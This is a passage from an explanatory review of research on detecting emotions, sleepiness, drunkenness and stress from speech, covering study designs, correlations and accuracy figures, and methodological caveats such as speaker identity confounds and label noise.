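Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026), in *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, let people speak freely and used much stronger models. Students at the University of Texas at Austin rated how content, sad and energetic they felt up to three times a day for three weeks. After each rating, the app asked them to describe their situation, thoughts and feelings aloud. The final set had 12,285 recordings from 934 students, lasting 25 seconds on average. The researchers compared several descriptions of each recording, including the output of a text encoder (RoBERTa) that read the transcript and a speech encoder (wav2vec 2.0) that heard the audio. These are the correlations with the students' own reports, for students whom the models had not met in training:

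| What the model used | Contentment | Sadness | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder on the transcript | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| LIWC word counts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Speech encoder on the audio | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 88 hand-made voice measurements | 0.15 | none | 0.11 |
| Everything together | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The models using the hand-made measurements gave nearly everyone the same sadness score, so there was no correlation to calculate. The speech encoder did far better, but some of that improvement may come from words instead of tone, since Koch and colleagues point out that such encoders also pick up some of what a person says. If the encoder had found much in the tone that the transcript lacked, combining the two should have helped more than it did. Even for energy, where one would most expect tone to matter, the correlation rose only from 0.32 to 0.35.

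LIWC's word counts worked here, although they had failed on the students in St. Louis, most likely because the prompt asked speakers to describe their feelings and people often respond to such a request by naming them. The count of sadness words was LIWC's best predictor of sadness. But when the researchers blanked out 68 explicit emotion words, the text encoder's correlations fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, so the rest of the description still contained most of the evidence.

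The table also overstates how well a system would detect changes in mood, because a model can score well on new speakers partly by recognising which students are generally content. In his dissertation, Koch used recordings from the same Texas project to compare predicting the reported mood with predicting how far it departed from the student's own median. Correlations for the reported mood were 0.34 for contentment, 0.32 for arousal and 0.24 for sadness. For departures from the median, they fell to 0.26 for contentment, 0.22 for arousal and 0.13 for sadness, so changes in sadness were the hardest to predict.

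Words alone can also be a poor guide to how strongly someone feels. *PAIR* (2026) describes a conversational companion that estimates users' emotions only from transcripts of their speech. Its arousal estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with the users' own ratings. Eight participants said it misjudged the strength of a feeling, and one distinguished venting from really being angry. Some adapted by softening their wording or stating outright how strongly they felt. Adding tone may not solve the problem, since a model that used the sound of speech had almost no success predicting felt arousal on MuSE.

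Words revealed a great deal about speakers' feelings when the subject mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, grade each MuSE monologue from 1 to 5 for how much its content mattered to the speaker. For monologues graded 5, the same model's estimates of valence from the transcript had a concordance of 0.8 with the speakers' own ratings. This fell to 0.49 at grade 4 and was close to zero at grades 1 and 2. The figure of 0.8 may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from only part of a collection of 273 monologues and the researchers checked just a tenth of the grades by hand. But the pattern makes sense, since it is easier to infer the feelings of a person describing a divorce than those of one describing a holiday destination. The person describing the divorce is also more likely to be in a vulnerable state.

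### Could tone be better than these tests suggest?

One criticism of the German study is that reading a set sentence aloud, such as one about a plate on a table, hides feeling. The Texas recordings allow a rough check, because people spoke freely and the researchers used the same 88 measurements. The correlation for how pleasant people felt was higher in the Texas recordings (0.15 for contentment) than in the German study (0.02 for valence). For arousal it was 0.11, about the same as in the German study. The comparison is loose because the two groups differed in age, country and rating scale, but it suggests that the reading task explains part of the failure on valence but little of the failure on arousal.

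The mood reports are noisy because a single tap on a six-point scale is a crude record of a feeling, and this noise pulls every correlation towards zero. In the standard formula, the measured correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability, which is the share of the variation in the reports that is real. If only half of it were real, a true correlation of 0.17 would be measured as 0.12. Correcting for that much noise makes a meaningful difference, but the link would still be weak. Noise also cannot explain why, in Texas, words predicted mood better than hand-made measurements of tone did, since both were tested against the same reports.

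It is fairer to criticize the use of hand-made measurements, and Koch and colleagues say that newer encoders might do better. The Texas study confirmed this but did not settle whether the gain came from tone. Testing a modern encoder on people who all read the same sentences would settle it, because the words could not help. Koch and colleagues could not run this test on their recordings because they had deleted the audio to protect participants' privacy.

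Speech models may misjudge emotion more because they lack a baseline for each speaker than because vocal features are weak signals. Li, Maddala and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students*, collected voice journals from 289 students over more than two months and compared each student mainly with their own usual voice. On days when students chose more negative emojis to describe their mood, they tended to speak more quietly and at a lower pitch. When a student's pitch was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a more negative report were about 20 per cent lower. These are small average associations within the data, not predictions about new recordings, and the authors' affiliations include Pandora Bio, the company behind the app used in the study. The results still suggest that a person's voice changes with mood in ways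 that comparisons between speakers would miss. Pitch also tended to fall with negative mood, whereas it rises with fear, so a system that detected only raised voices would overlook these students on their bad days.

The most serious limitation is that strong feelings are rare in daily samples. The Texas students' average sadness was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 3. The German participants could skip the recording and did so for about a third of the prompts. People in the middle of a panic attack or a furious argument are unlikely to stop and read nine sentences into a phone. Koch, Harari and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underrepresents intense moments. So the weak correlation of 0.12 describes how well tone tracks small emotional changes on ordinary evenings. Voices may still reveal terror, as the pilots' recordings suggest.

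### Do expressions reliably signal emotion?

Psychologists have long argued about whether feelings have recognisable outward signs, and have mostly focused on faces. According to one tradition, each basic emotion, such as anger or fear, has its own expression and pattern of bodily change, which people everywhere share. If that is right, poor results from voice systems are an engineering problem, and better models will detect these patterns in the voice.

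Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues disputed this view in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review of research on facial movements. They accepted that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But angry people often don't scowl, people who aren't angry sometimes do, and the pattern varies with culture and situation. A scowl is therefore weak evidence of what a particular person feels. According to Koch, such criticism led several technology companies to withdraw their facial emotion recognition services.

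Dacher Keltner, Jeffrey Brooks and Alan Cowen defend a different position, semantic space theory, in a recent paper. They agree that emotions do not fall into a few sharply separated types. Drawing on large studies of experience, expression and physiology, they argue for more than twenty kinds of emotion that blend into one another. They reject the constructivist view, which Barrett has done most to develop, that emotions reduce to a few basic dimensions, such as valence and arousal, plus the concepts people use to interpret them. Cowen founded Hume AI, the emotion-recognition company that lists the paper, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

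The two sides are partly answering different questions. Listeners might reliably distinguish twenty or more kinds of expression and still learn little from hearing one about whether the speaker feels the matching emotion. A product that claims to detect feelings depends on that link between expression and feeling, which the experience-sampling studies address directly for voices. Their results in everyday life fit Barrett's caution better. A defender of expressions can fairly reply that no one expected mild, everyday contentment to have a distinctive expression.

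On either view, a system should be able to return more than one emotion per recording. In *Semantic Differentiation in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), people watched film clips, each meant to evoke a particular emotion, and rated what they felt. They reported the intended emotion 97 per cent of the time, but 89 per cent of the time they also reported others, and in more than a fifth of cases one of those others was the strongest. A clip meant to make people sad may leave them mostly angry, and it would be wrong to label what they say next as "sad".

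## Can a model hear that someone is tired or drunk?

Researchers can check tiredness and drunkenness against hours awake, blood alcohol and similar facts, which are firmer evidence than they have for emotions. Most of the proposed uses are about safety. In the United States, car crashes related to sleepiness killed 697 people in 2019, according to *Speech Tasks Relevant to Sleepiness Determined with Deep Transfer Learning* (2021). But the same technology would help a dishonest seller pick out tired callers.

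### The 2019 sleepiness challenge

Six years before its emotion competition, the Interspeech conference ran a contest on sleepiness. Teams received the SLEEP corpus, about 16,500 clips from 915 German speakers. According to *Deep Neural Baselines for Computational Paralinguistics* (2019), the clips last about four seconds each and come from tasks, such as reading a text aloud, that the speakers did between 6 p.m. and midnight. The teams had to predict each clip's score on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting sleep).

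The winning system reached a correlation of 0.387, against 0.343 for the organisers' baseline. It therefore accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation in how the clips ranked. Newer deep-learning systems have not beaten it. Martin, Salin and colleagues list four in *How does human hearing estimates sleepiness from speech?*, with correlations between 0.325 and 0.383.

*The INTERSPEECH 2011 Speaker State Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier contest with an easier task. Teams only had to separate very sleepy speech from the rest, using recordings of 99 people who took part in sleep-deprivation studies. The organisers deleted 188 test recordings in which the words revealed the answer, such as "I'm very tired". The organisers' baseline had a balanced accuracy of 70.3 per cent, and the best entry reached 71.7 per cent.

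In both contests, the label averages the speaker's own sleepiness rating with the ratings of two assistants who could hear the speaker. The models therefore had to predict both how sleepy the person felt and how sleepy they sounded to someone else. Martin, Ferron and colleagues, in *Physiological vs. Subjective Sleepiness*, call this label contamination and add that nobody in sleep medicine has validated the combined score.

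### Two groups of listeners

Huckvale, Beke and Ikushima (2020), in *Prediction of Sleepiness Ratings from Voice by Man and Machine*, tested whether people could judge sleepiness from four seconds of speech. They played 90 of the clips, ten for each level of the scale, to 26 British listeners. They put every listener's ratings on a common scale and averaged the ratings for each clip. These averages had a correlation of 0.72 with the labels, nearly twice that of the best system. The listeners managed this mainly by sorting the clips into three broad levels of sleepiness.

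Martin, Rouas and colleagues played the same clips in the same order to 30 French listeners in a replication also titled *Prediction of Sleepiness Ratings from Voice by Man and Machine*. The French listeners' pooled correlation was only 0.41. With whichever cut-off worked best, the British listeners' averages separated the very sleepy clips from the others with a balanced accuracy of 93.6 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent for the French listeners' averages. Eleven of the French listeners knew at least a little German, but they did not do significantly better than the others.

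Much of the gap probably comes from averaging the ratings. Averaging cancels out mistakes that differ from one listener to the next but preserves mistakes that everyone makes, and the French listeners agreed with each other far more than the British listeners did. Before averaging, the French ratings were slightly better, with a correlation of 0.32 against 0.25. The figure of 0.72 therefore describes the combined judgment of 26 people, and a single person listening to a short clip from a stranger does much worse.

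The 0.72 also isn't quite comparable with the contest scores, because the 90 clips include as many extreme cases as middling ones, which makes them easier to rank. When Martin, Salin and colleagues trained three simple models on just these clips, the correlations with the labels were between 0.44 and 0.46, slightly higher than for the pooled French listeners.

They also trained a separate model to imitate each French listener, to find out which cues people had used. Many listeners associated sleepiness with longer voiceless stretches. But these stretches correlated only weakly with the sleepiness labels (0.13), so people may share an idea of what a sleepy voice sounds like that is only partly right.

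### Flaws in the recordings

The SLEEP corpus has about 18 clips per speaker, and each speaker's sleepiness varied little between them. If one woman supplied 18 clips labelled 7 or 8 and one man supplied 18 labelled 2 or 3, a model could fit all 36 labels by recognising the two voices, without learning anything useful about a third person. Huckvale and colleagues blame this link between identity and sleepiness for the failure of the contest systems. The clips may also be too short, as Martin, Ferron and colleagues put the minimum length for software at around 20 seconds.

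A deeper problem is that "sleepy" covers several conditions. In *How to Design a Relevant Corpus for Sleepiness Detection Through Voice?*, Martin, Rouas and colleagues (2021) distinguish the feeling of sleepiness from the body's readiness to fall asleep, and both from fatigue, which they define as exhaustion linked to effort. Someone can be exhausted after a day's work and still unable to sleep.

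Martin, Ferron and colleagues tested whether people are better at hearing how sleepy a speaker feels or how quickly the speaker falls asleep. They used 30-second recordings of 20 patients at a sleep clinic in Bordeaux, each reading aloud just before a nap. Of 71 listeners, some estimated how sleepy the patient reported feeling, and others estimated how quickly the patient fell asleep. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was about 0.30 for reported sleepiness and 0.46 for the speed of falling asleep. The two groups used different rating tools, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that listeners have more trouble judging how quickly someone will fall asleep, which matters most for driving.

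Reading mistakes may reveal more about sleepiness than the sound of the voice does. The 2021 paper reviews earlier work on patients from the same clinic, in which voice measurements identified those prone to falling asleep in the daytime with a balanced accuracy of 60 per cent. A system based on the patients' reading errors reached 82.6 per cent, but people had to mark the errors by hand.

### Hours awake instead of ratings

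Researchers can avoid sleepiness ratings by predicting how long someone has been awake. This is useful because people's ratings of their own sleepiness don't always match their performance. *Predicting fatigue and psychophysiological test performance from speech for safety-critical environments* cites a study in which self-ratings had an average correlation of 0.57 with performance on reaction-time tests, but a large study of shift workers at a paper mill found no correlation. For the same paper, researchers kept aerospace professionals awake for up to 60 hours and had them read aloud at intervals. Their models estimated the time since sleep with an average error of about 10 hours.

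That error is too large for everyday use, where the question is usually whether someone has been up for 4 hours or 16. *Meta-Learning Approaches for Speaker-Dependent Voice Fatigue Models* (Polle, Norbury and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test on ordinary working days, which followed 1,185 shift workers for two weeks. At the start and end of each shift, participants read a text aloud into their own device and answered questions about themselves, which produced 10,286 usable recordings. The team ran the first 20 seconds of each reading through Trillsson, an encoder trained to capture how people speak. The models then predicted how many hours ago the speaker had last slept. In a simpler version, they predicted whether it had been at least 10 hours, which was true of 45 per cent of the recordings.

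Polle and colleagues compared a model that knew nothing about the speaker with several that could use earlier recordings of the same person, along with the hours awake for each one. These are the results when six or seven such recordings were available:

| Model | Uses the speaker's earlier recordings? | AUC (10 hours or more) | Correlation with hours awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for everybody | No | 0.679 | 0.373 |
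| Conventional statistical adjustment for each speaker | Yes | 0.721 | 0.442 |
| Differences between two recordings | Yes | 0.755 | 0.500 |
| Closest match to the speaker's rested or tired voice | Yes | 0.763 | not tested |
| Transformer reading the whole history | Yes | 0.777 | 0.546 |

The model correctly picks which of two speakers has been awake longer about two times in three without a history, and nearly four times in five with one. Its estimates of hours awake are still imprecise. The typical error was 5.6 hours without a history and 5.0 with one, compared with about 6 for a program that always answered with the average of 8 hours.

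Time since sleep is also only one part of fatigue, as Polle and colleagues acknowledge. A nurse who got up an hour ago after a terrible night counts as rested by that measure. A worker at the end of a shift may also have been talking for hours or raising their voice over machinery, so the model might partly be detecting a strained voice. The body clock may also play a part. Van Puyvelde and colleagues describe a study of 12 bomber crew members on simulated 36-hour missions. Their pitch fell and their words became shorter in the early morning, around the time their mental performance was lowest. The study of aerospace staff, by contrast, found no reliable effect of the time of day on the voice.

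### How a personal baseline helps

The model of differences shows most clearly how earlier recordings help. It learned from pairs of recordings of the same person how a change in the voice relates to a change in hours awake. Suppose a nurse has earlier recordings from 2 and 14 hours after waking. The model compares today's recording with the first and estimates that she has been awake 9 hours longer, or 11 hours in total. It compares today's recording with the second and estimates 1 hour less, or 13 hours. Its final estimate is the average, 12 hours. Constant influences on her voice, such as her accent or the size of her larynx, largely drop out of the comparison.

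The matching model builds an average of the speaker's rested recordings and an average of her tired ones, then checks which is closer to the new recording. The transformer, the type of network behind large language models, predicts the next value from the sequence of earlier recordings and their hours. It has the advantage of working for new speakers, though less accurately.

All of these methods need to know how long the speaker had been awake at each earlier recording. Polle and colleagues imagine users reporting their fatigue for a few days, after which the system would rely on speech alone. A company with an archive of someone's calls would usually have no record of when she had slept, so it could not reach an AUC of 0.78 unless it got that information some other way. An employer is better placed because it knows the rota.

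All the methods also did worse on women than on men, although 55 per cent of the participants were women. They did markedly worse on speakers of American English than on British or Spanish speakers, and most did worse on people under 40. Honig, Batliner and colleagues (2014) had earlier found a large gap between the sexes in the recordings from the 2011 contest, which they attributed mainly to women showing their sleepiness less than men.

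Five employees of thymia, a London company with an interest in the result, wrote the 2025 study. Personnel Today, a human resources magazine, has reported that thymia plans to gather data from shift workers across the UK and train an AI tool to identify symptoms of fatigue.

### A high score with no voice at all

Polle and colleagues ran a control that many product tests would omit. When shift workers record themselves before and after work, their recordings alternate between rested and tired, so a model that sees the earlier answers could do well by giving the opposite of the last one. To measure this effect, the team replaced the features of every recording with the same average values, which left the model with no information about anyone's voice. On sequences that alternated between the two states, it scored an AUC of 0.922, far above the best result from speech.

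The same model without audio scored 0.75 on fixed-length sequences in which the two states were balanced, probably by tracking which state was due. When Polle and colleagues put the recordings in random order, its score fell to 0.50, which is chance level. They therefore shuffled the order in all their main experiments, so the alternation cannot explain the 0.78. Recordings from a product in daily use would not be shuffled, so the product could have an excellent record without using the voice at all. A buyer could find this out only by asking for the score of a version given the schedule but no sound.

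Shuffling doesn't remove every shortcut. Each day, all the participants read the same text before work and a different one after it. Speech encoders retain some information about the words, so if some texts were read mostly after work, a model could have learned to associate those texts with long hours awake. Polle and colleagues do not report a test for this.

### Two short nights

*Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* (Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller French experiment that dealt with that problem by giving each participant her passages in a random order. Twenty-two healthy women aged 30 to 50 slept in a laboratory. After a normal night, they read aloud from *The Count of Monte Cristo* at three times of day. They then slept no more than three hours a night for two nights and read again at the same times. A classifier had to decide whether a 15-second fragment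 came from before or after the short nights.

The score depended heavily on whether the classifier had been trained on the speaker's voice. When the researchers tested it on a woman who was not in the training data, balanced accuracy was 0.56, barely better than chance. When they split the fragments at random, so that the same women appeared in training and testing, it rose to 0.77. Separate classifiers for each woman averaged 0.86. A vendor could quote any of these figures, but only 0.56 applies to a new customer.

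The women's voices changed in various ways, which helps to explain the difference. Some spoke more flatly after the short nights, as earlier researchers had expected, while others became more animated. A rule that equates flat speech with tiredness would misclassify the animated women. Most of the women felt sleepier than after the normal night, but a few reported feeling less sleepy, despite having slept just as little.

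The individual scores may still overstate how well the classifiers detect sleep loss. Any two readings by the same person differ a little, and the classifiers could often tell apart two sessions from the same day, when the amount of sleep had not changed. They did better on sessions from before and after the short nights, and Thoret and colleagues take the extra accuracy as evidence of sleep loss. But those sessions were also two days apart, and without a comparison group who slept normally, the effect of lost sleep is hard to separate from other changes, such as growing used to the task.

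The timing of an answer may be a simpler clue than the sound of the voice. In *Predicting subjective sleepiness during auditory cognitive testing using voice signaling analysis*, Te, Boland and colleagues (2025) gave 16 older adults with a history of insomnia a weekly memory test on their phones. The participants took longer to start speaking when they reported being sleepier. A prediction model reached an F1 score of 0.80, but it also used the participants' mood, age and caffeine intake, so it is unclear how much the voice contributed. A slow reply could also come from a hard question or from stress.

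### Alcohol

Researchers can label drunkenness much more reliably than tiredness. For the second task in the 2011 contest, volunteers in Germany chose how drunk they wanted to get, drank the calculated amount and waited 20 minutes. Staff then took a breath test and a blood sample, and the volunteers did speaking tasks straight away. At least two weeks later, they came back and spoke sober in the same place. Schuller and colleagues selected 77 men and 77 women and asked teams to decide whether each recording came from someone with a blood alcohol level above 0.05 per cent.

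The organisers' baseline had a balanced accuracy of 65.9 per cent. *Intoxicated speech detection by fusion of speaker normalized hierarchical features* (Bone, Black and colleagues, 2011) reached 70.5 per cent with a system that, among other things, adjusted the measurements for each speaker. The 79 listeners in *Attention, sobriety checkpoint!* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2011) did worse than either system, averaging 55.8 per cent, which is not much better than guessing.

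These scores are close to those in the same contest's sleepiness task, where the labels were much less reliable. So poor labels can't be the only reason models struggle with tiredness. Even when laboratory tests confirm a speaker's state, the change in their voice can be small compared with the differences between people. The contest's cut-off also made the alcohol task harder by counting volunteers who had drunk a little, with readings as low as 0.28, as sober.

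Better speech encoders have not solved the problem. In *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (Greer, Fleig and colleagues, 2026), 18 drivers drank enough alcohol to reach 0.08 per cent on a breath test, the legal limit for driving in most of the United States. They read short phrases, including requests to a car's voice assistant, before drinking and again about 30 minutes afterwards. The best model, built on WavLM, had an AUC of about 0.65 on drivers it had not encountered before. The 88 hand-made measurements of eGeMAPS scored 0.59, and wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.55. Results also varied widely between drivers, with some people's speech changing clearly and others' hardly at all.

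A personal baseline made little difference here. The researchers subtracted each driver's sober recording from the later one, which shows how much the voice changed but not whether alcohol caused the change. The shift-worker models had examples of each person both rested and tired, but this system had no earlier drunk recording of the driver. The sample was also very small, so a larger study might find a benefit.

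Even a model that matched the breathalyser perfectly would not fully measure how impaired a speaker is. Greer and colleagues point out that some people are visibly impaired below the legal limit, while others show few signs well above it.

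## Do stress and mental effort show in pitch, pauses and hesitations?

No single measurement confirms that someone is stressed, partly because researchers use "stress" for three different conditions. Bodily arousal is the physical response to a threat, in which the heart speeds up, the palms sweat and the adrenal glands release more of the hormone cortisol. Reported strain is how stressed people say they feel. Mental load is the effort that a task demands, such as holding a phone number in mind while talking.

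Schewski, Magimai Doss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech* that mental load can cause stress when a task demands more than a person can manage. *Coping with Stress in Athletes* cites a review of experiments in which volunteers spoke before judges. Only about a quarter of the experiments found a significant correlation between the volunteers' cortisol and how stressed they felt. A voice system could therefore detect a speaker's hormonal stress response and miss how stressed they feel, or the reverse. *Insights on Modelling Physiological, Appraisal, and Affective Indicators of Stress* (2022) predicts cortisol, the speakers' appraisal of the situation and their reported mood separately.

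### A speech and some arithmetic before judges

Psychologists usually stress volunteers in the laboratory with the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview. In the version described in *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, volunteers have five minutes to prepare and then speak for five minutes about why they suit their favourite job. For the last five minutes they count backwards from 2043 in steps of 17. Two judges in lab coats watch without encouraging them, and a camera records them. Researchers take saliva samples to measure cortisol, which peaks about 20 minutes after the stress begins, and often record heart rate or sweating too.

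The test reliably raises cortisol, but it mixes all three kinds of stress and makes people talk, which is itself physical work. In *The need for a neutral speaking period*, blood pressure, breathing rate and skin conductance all differed between sitting in silence and talking about something neutral. Talking alone accounted for 36 to 77 per cent of the response that researchers would normally have attributed to emotion.

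Voice studies at least compare speech with speech, but people speak differently to a panel than to one researcher in a quiet room, even if the panel doesn't frighten them. The better experiments therefore include a milder interview, in which volunteers do much the same thing without being judged.

### How much does pitch rise?

Schewski and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of stress and average pitch, and 15 found a significant rise. Loudness also tended to rise, while jitter, shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio showed no consistent pattern. This tally doesn't show how large the effects were.

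*The Fundamental Frequency of Voice as a Potential Stress Biomarker* (de Lacerda Veiga, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies with 583 participants. Pitch rose under stress by 0.55 standard deviations on average. If women's average pitch had a standard deviation of 20 hertz, this would be a rise of 11 hertz. With bell-shaped distributions, this effect corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65.

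Even that is probably too high, because small studies that find nothing are less likely to be published, and the pooled results were lopsided in the way one would expect if such studies were missing. When de Lacerda Veiga and colleagues used a standard method to estimate and add the missing results, the effect fell to 0.17 (an AUC of about 0.55), and its margin of error included zero. The correction is rough, especially when studies differ as much as these do, so the true average may well lie between the uncorrected and corrected figures.

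The effect was 0.79 among people who spoke freely and 0.14, which was not statistically significant, among those who spoke a fixed text. Perhaps reading aloud makes stress harder to hear. But a fixed text also keeps the words the same, whereas speaking freely in an exam differs from chatting beforehand in topic and audience as well as stress. The fixed-text group also includes an experiment in which people described pictures in their own words, so the comparison does not fully separate free speech from fixed text.

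De Lacerda Veiga and colleagues also report a significant effect in women but not in men. The estimates were almost the same, 0.71 for women and 0.68 for men, but the male-only groups had just 39 people in total, so the result does not mean that stress is harder to detect in men's voices.

### Does the voice follow the stress or the occasion?

If stress hormones or the nervous system raise the pitch of the voice, people with a stronger bodily response should show a larger rise. Pisanski, Nowak and Sorokowski (2016), in *Individual differences in cortisol stress response predict increases in voice pitch*, found this pattern among 34 women taking an oral exam. A larger study, *Multimodal stress detection* (Pisanski, Kobylarek and colleagues, 2018), gave it little support. Its 80 men and women took the Trier test, a stressful interview, and on average both their pitch and their cortisol rose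 clearly. But cortisol only weakly predicted the change in pitch among the women, and among the men the weak predictor was skin temperature instead.

In *VoStress*, Oesten, Richer and colleagues gave 20 people, most of them women, a stressful interview and a friendly one on consecutive days, in random order, to control for the interview setting. Cortisol rose more in the stressful interview. Nine of 48 voice measurements differed between the two, including shimmer, which fell under stress, and several measures of the vocal tract's resonances. Average pitch was not one of the nine. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in pitch, but the result suggests that some of the rise in other studies comes from speaking to a panel rather than from stress.

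Another way to remove the audience is to record people after the stressful task. Kappen, Vanhollebeke and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic and prosodic speech features reflect physiological stress*, did this with two tasks on different days. One was mental arithmetic, made stressful by unfavourable comparison with others. The other was Cyberball, a computer game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. Each task had a calmer version for comparison, and afterwards people described a screenshot in their own words. The effects below are in standard deviations:

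| Measure | Arithmetic with negative comparison | Exclusion from the game |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance responses | 0.72 | 0.29 (not significant) |
| Reported stress | 0.85 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Negative mood | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Pitch | 0.52 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Voiced segments per second (a measure of speech rate) | 1.03 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Jitter | −0.62 | −0.24 (not significant) |

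Being left out of a ball game made people feel worse without measurably changing their voices. Kappen and colleagues conclude that the voice reflects the body's stress response and not bad mood alone. This is plausible, but reported stress also rose only in the arithmetic task, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of bodily arousal from that of feeling stressed. The margin of error for pitch after the ball game extends to 0.50, nearly as large as the effect found after arithmetic.

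*Voice as objective biomarker of stress* (Menne, Lindsay and colleagues, 2025) reports the most carefully controlled of these experiments, and its results were the least encouraging. In it, 82 people read the same 20 short sentences before and after putting a hand in water. For 43 of them, the water was at 3 to 5 degrees, and they believed a camera was filming their reactions. The other 39 had warm water and no camera. Cortisol and anger rose in the cold-water group and fell in the warm-water group, but average pitch did not rise significantly after cold water. Both groups read faster and paused less the second time, so without the warm-water group, the effects of practice might have been mistaken for effects of stress.

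Menne and colleagues, whose affiliations include the speech-analysis company ki:elements, emphasize the links they found between cortisol and the voice. The strongest correlation in the cold-water group as a whole was −0.18, between changes in cortisol and in loudness, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation. They also report correlations of 0.10 as significant, which would be impossible with 43 independent people. They seem to have counted each person's 20 sentences as separate evidence, which makes weak links look more certain than they are.

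### Detectors tested on new speakers

Oesten and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the stressful interviews from the friendly ones and tested them on people who were not in the training data. The best classifier was right for 32 of the 40 interviews, or 80 per cent, where guessing would give 50. It recognised 18 of the 20 friendly interviews but only 14 of the 20 stressful ones. The 80 per cent figure is promising but uncertain, because with 40 interviews luck alone could easily shift it by ten points, and it was the highest score among many combinations of methods.

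Menne and colleagues' best classifier had an AUC of 0.55 on new speakers, barely above chance, even though it used the change in each person's voice between the two readings. In the interviews people spoke under stress, whereas in the cold-water experiment they read the sentences afterwards. Because the sentences were fixed, the classifier also couldn't use the content or style of people's answers. A call centre's classifier could use these, but its callers would have different problems, phones and accents.

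A detector that works in one laboratory task may be recognising the task rather than the speaker's stress or mental effort. A fair test would train it on mock interviews, for instance, and try it on phone calls, but researchers have rarely done this. According to *How Reliable Are Multimodal Signals of Conversational State?* (2026), earlier work on mental load in speech, including a 2014 Interspeech contest, stayed within one task and one collection of recordings. So there is little reason to assume that a detector's score would carry over to another setting.

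As with emotion, the choice of label matters. Norden, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Detection of Subjective, Annotated and Physiological Stress Responses from Video Data*, warn that a detector trained on observers' ratings may fail to predict either how stressed people feel or how their bodies respond. Oesten and colleagues, summarising that work, report that the detectors matched the observers' ratings better than they matched cortisol levels.

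### Stress on ordinary days

Work stress can last all week, much longer than the few minutes of stress in a laboratory study. Langer, König and colleagues (2022), in *Vocal-Stress Diary*, asked 111 working adults to send voice messages and report their work stressors for a week. Reporting more stressors was associated with faster and louder speech. The Independent reported that people's voices changed on the days when they listed more stressors, so each person served as their own baseline. People with a lot to do may also hurry through a voice message, and it is hard to tell haste from strain in the recordings.

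The largest study of everyday stress found no consistent link between stress and the voice. *Voice Signatures of Momentary Psychological Stress in Real-Life Environments* (Topalian, Elbeji and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings that 4,155 French and English speakers made at home. Each person rated their stress from 1 to 5, read a passage from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and held an "aah" for as long as possible. No voice measurement was linked to stress in every combination of language, gender and task, and there were no links for men reading the passage in either language. Where pitch was linked to stress, the more stressed people had lower voices, the reverse of the usual laboratory result.

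This study recorded each person once and compared different people, so it could not detect whether a person's voice changes under stress. The question asked whether people felt tense, restless, nervous or anxious, or lost sleep over a troubled mind, "these days", so despite the paper's title it was not about the moment of recording. Someone going through a hard month may be calm while reading a text aloud at home.

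Recordings of real emergencies capture how people speak at the time, but there are few of them. In Schewski and colleagues' review, callers to an emergency service had higher-pitched voices under stress. Another study of phone calls between a power-system operator and his superior before a New York blackout found no consistent change in the men's voices, although listeners judged higher-pitched, louder and more variable speech to be stressed. As with sleepiness, people seem to share an idea of how a stressed person sounds that doesn't always fit the speaker.

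### What hesitations reveal

People usually hesitate because their next words are not ready, which can happen with a rare word, an unfamiliar topic or a second language as well as under strain. Some people say "um" in almost every sentence and others hardly ever do, whatever their mood, so a system that counts fillers needs a baseline for each speaker, just as one that measures loudness does. Stuttering makes hesitations even harder to interpret, because people who stutter repeat sounds and block on words whether or not they are calm. For this reason, Bauerly, Jones and Miller (2019), in *Effects of Social Stress on Autonomic, Behavioral, and Acoustic Parameters*, measured the effects of giving a stressful speech on both adults who stutter and adults who do not.

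Stress seems to add hesitations when people have to compose what they say. *Acute stress reduces speech fluency* (Buchanan, Laures-Gore and Duff, 2014) compared the Trier test with a milder version. Under stress, people produced more words but also paused more, especially those whose heart rate and cortisol rose most. The Psychologist, a British magazine, attributes the pauses to people taking longer to find words under stress. It adds that the pauses could instead cause the stress, since noticing yourself getting stuck in front of judges may be stressful.

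The position of a hesitation may also be informative. Speakers may pause between phrases to breathe, but a pause within a phrase more often means they are looking for a word. In a study of young and older adults, those who took the stressful version of the test produced more silent pauses of at least a second and more fillers within phrases than those who took the mild version. The increase in fillers was larger for the older speakers. Neither age group rated the stressful version as more stressful, so the hesitations may have reflected the difficulty of the situation more than any feeling of strain.

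Pauses don't always increase, however. Schewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which fear and anger, brought on by reading emotional stories, made people speak faster, with fewer and shorter pauses. The French women in Topalian and colleagues' study paused for less time when reading if they were more stressed. A system that treats long silences as a sign of distress would miss frightened people who talk quickly.

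### Does mental load have its own signature?

The evidence is mixed on whether a second task that takes up attention makes speakers hesitate more, as it should if hesitations reflect planning. In one experiment that Schewski and colleagues review, people who said sentences while remembering letters or positions made more errors, but they also spoke faster and with fewer breaks, and their pitch did not change. Pilots in simulated combat flights, by contrast, spoke more slowly as their mental load grew. Perhaps the first group hurried to finish before they forgot the letters or positions, while the pilots had other things to do between words.

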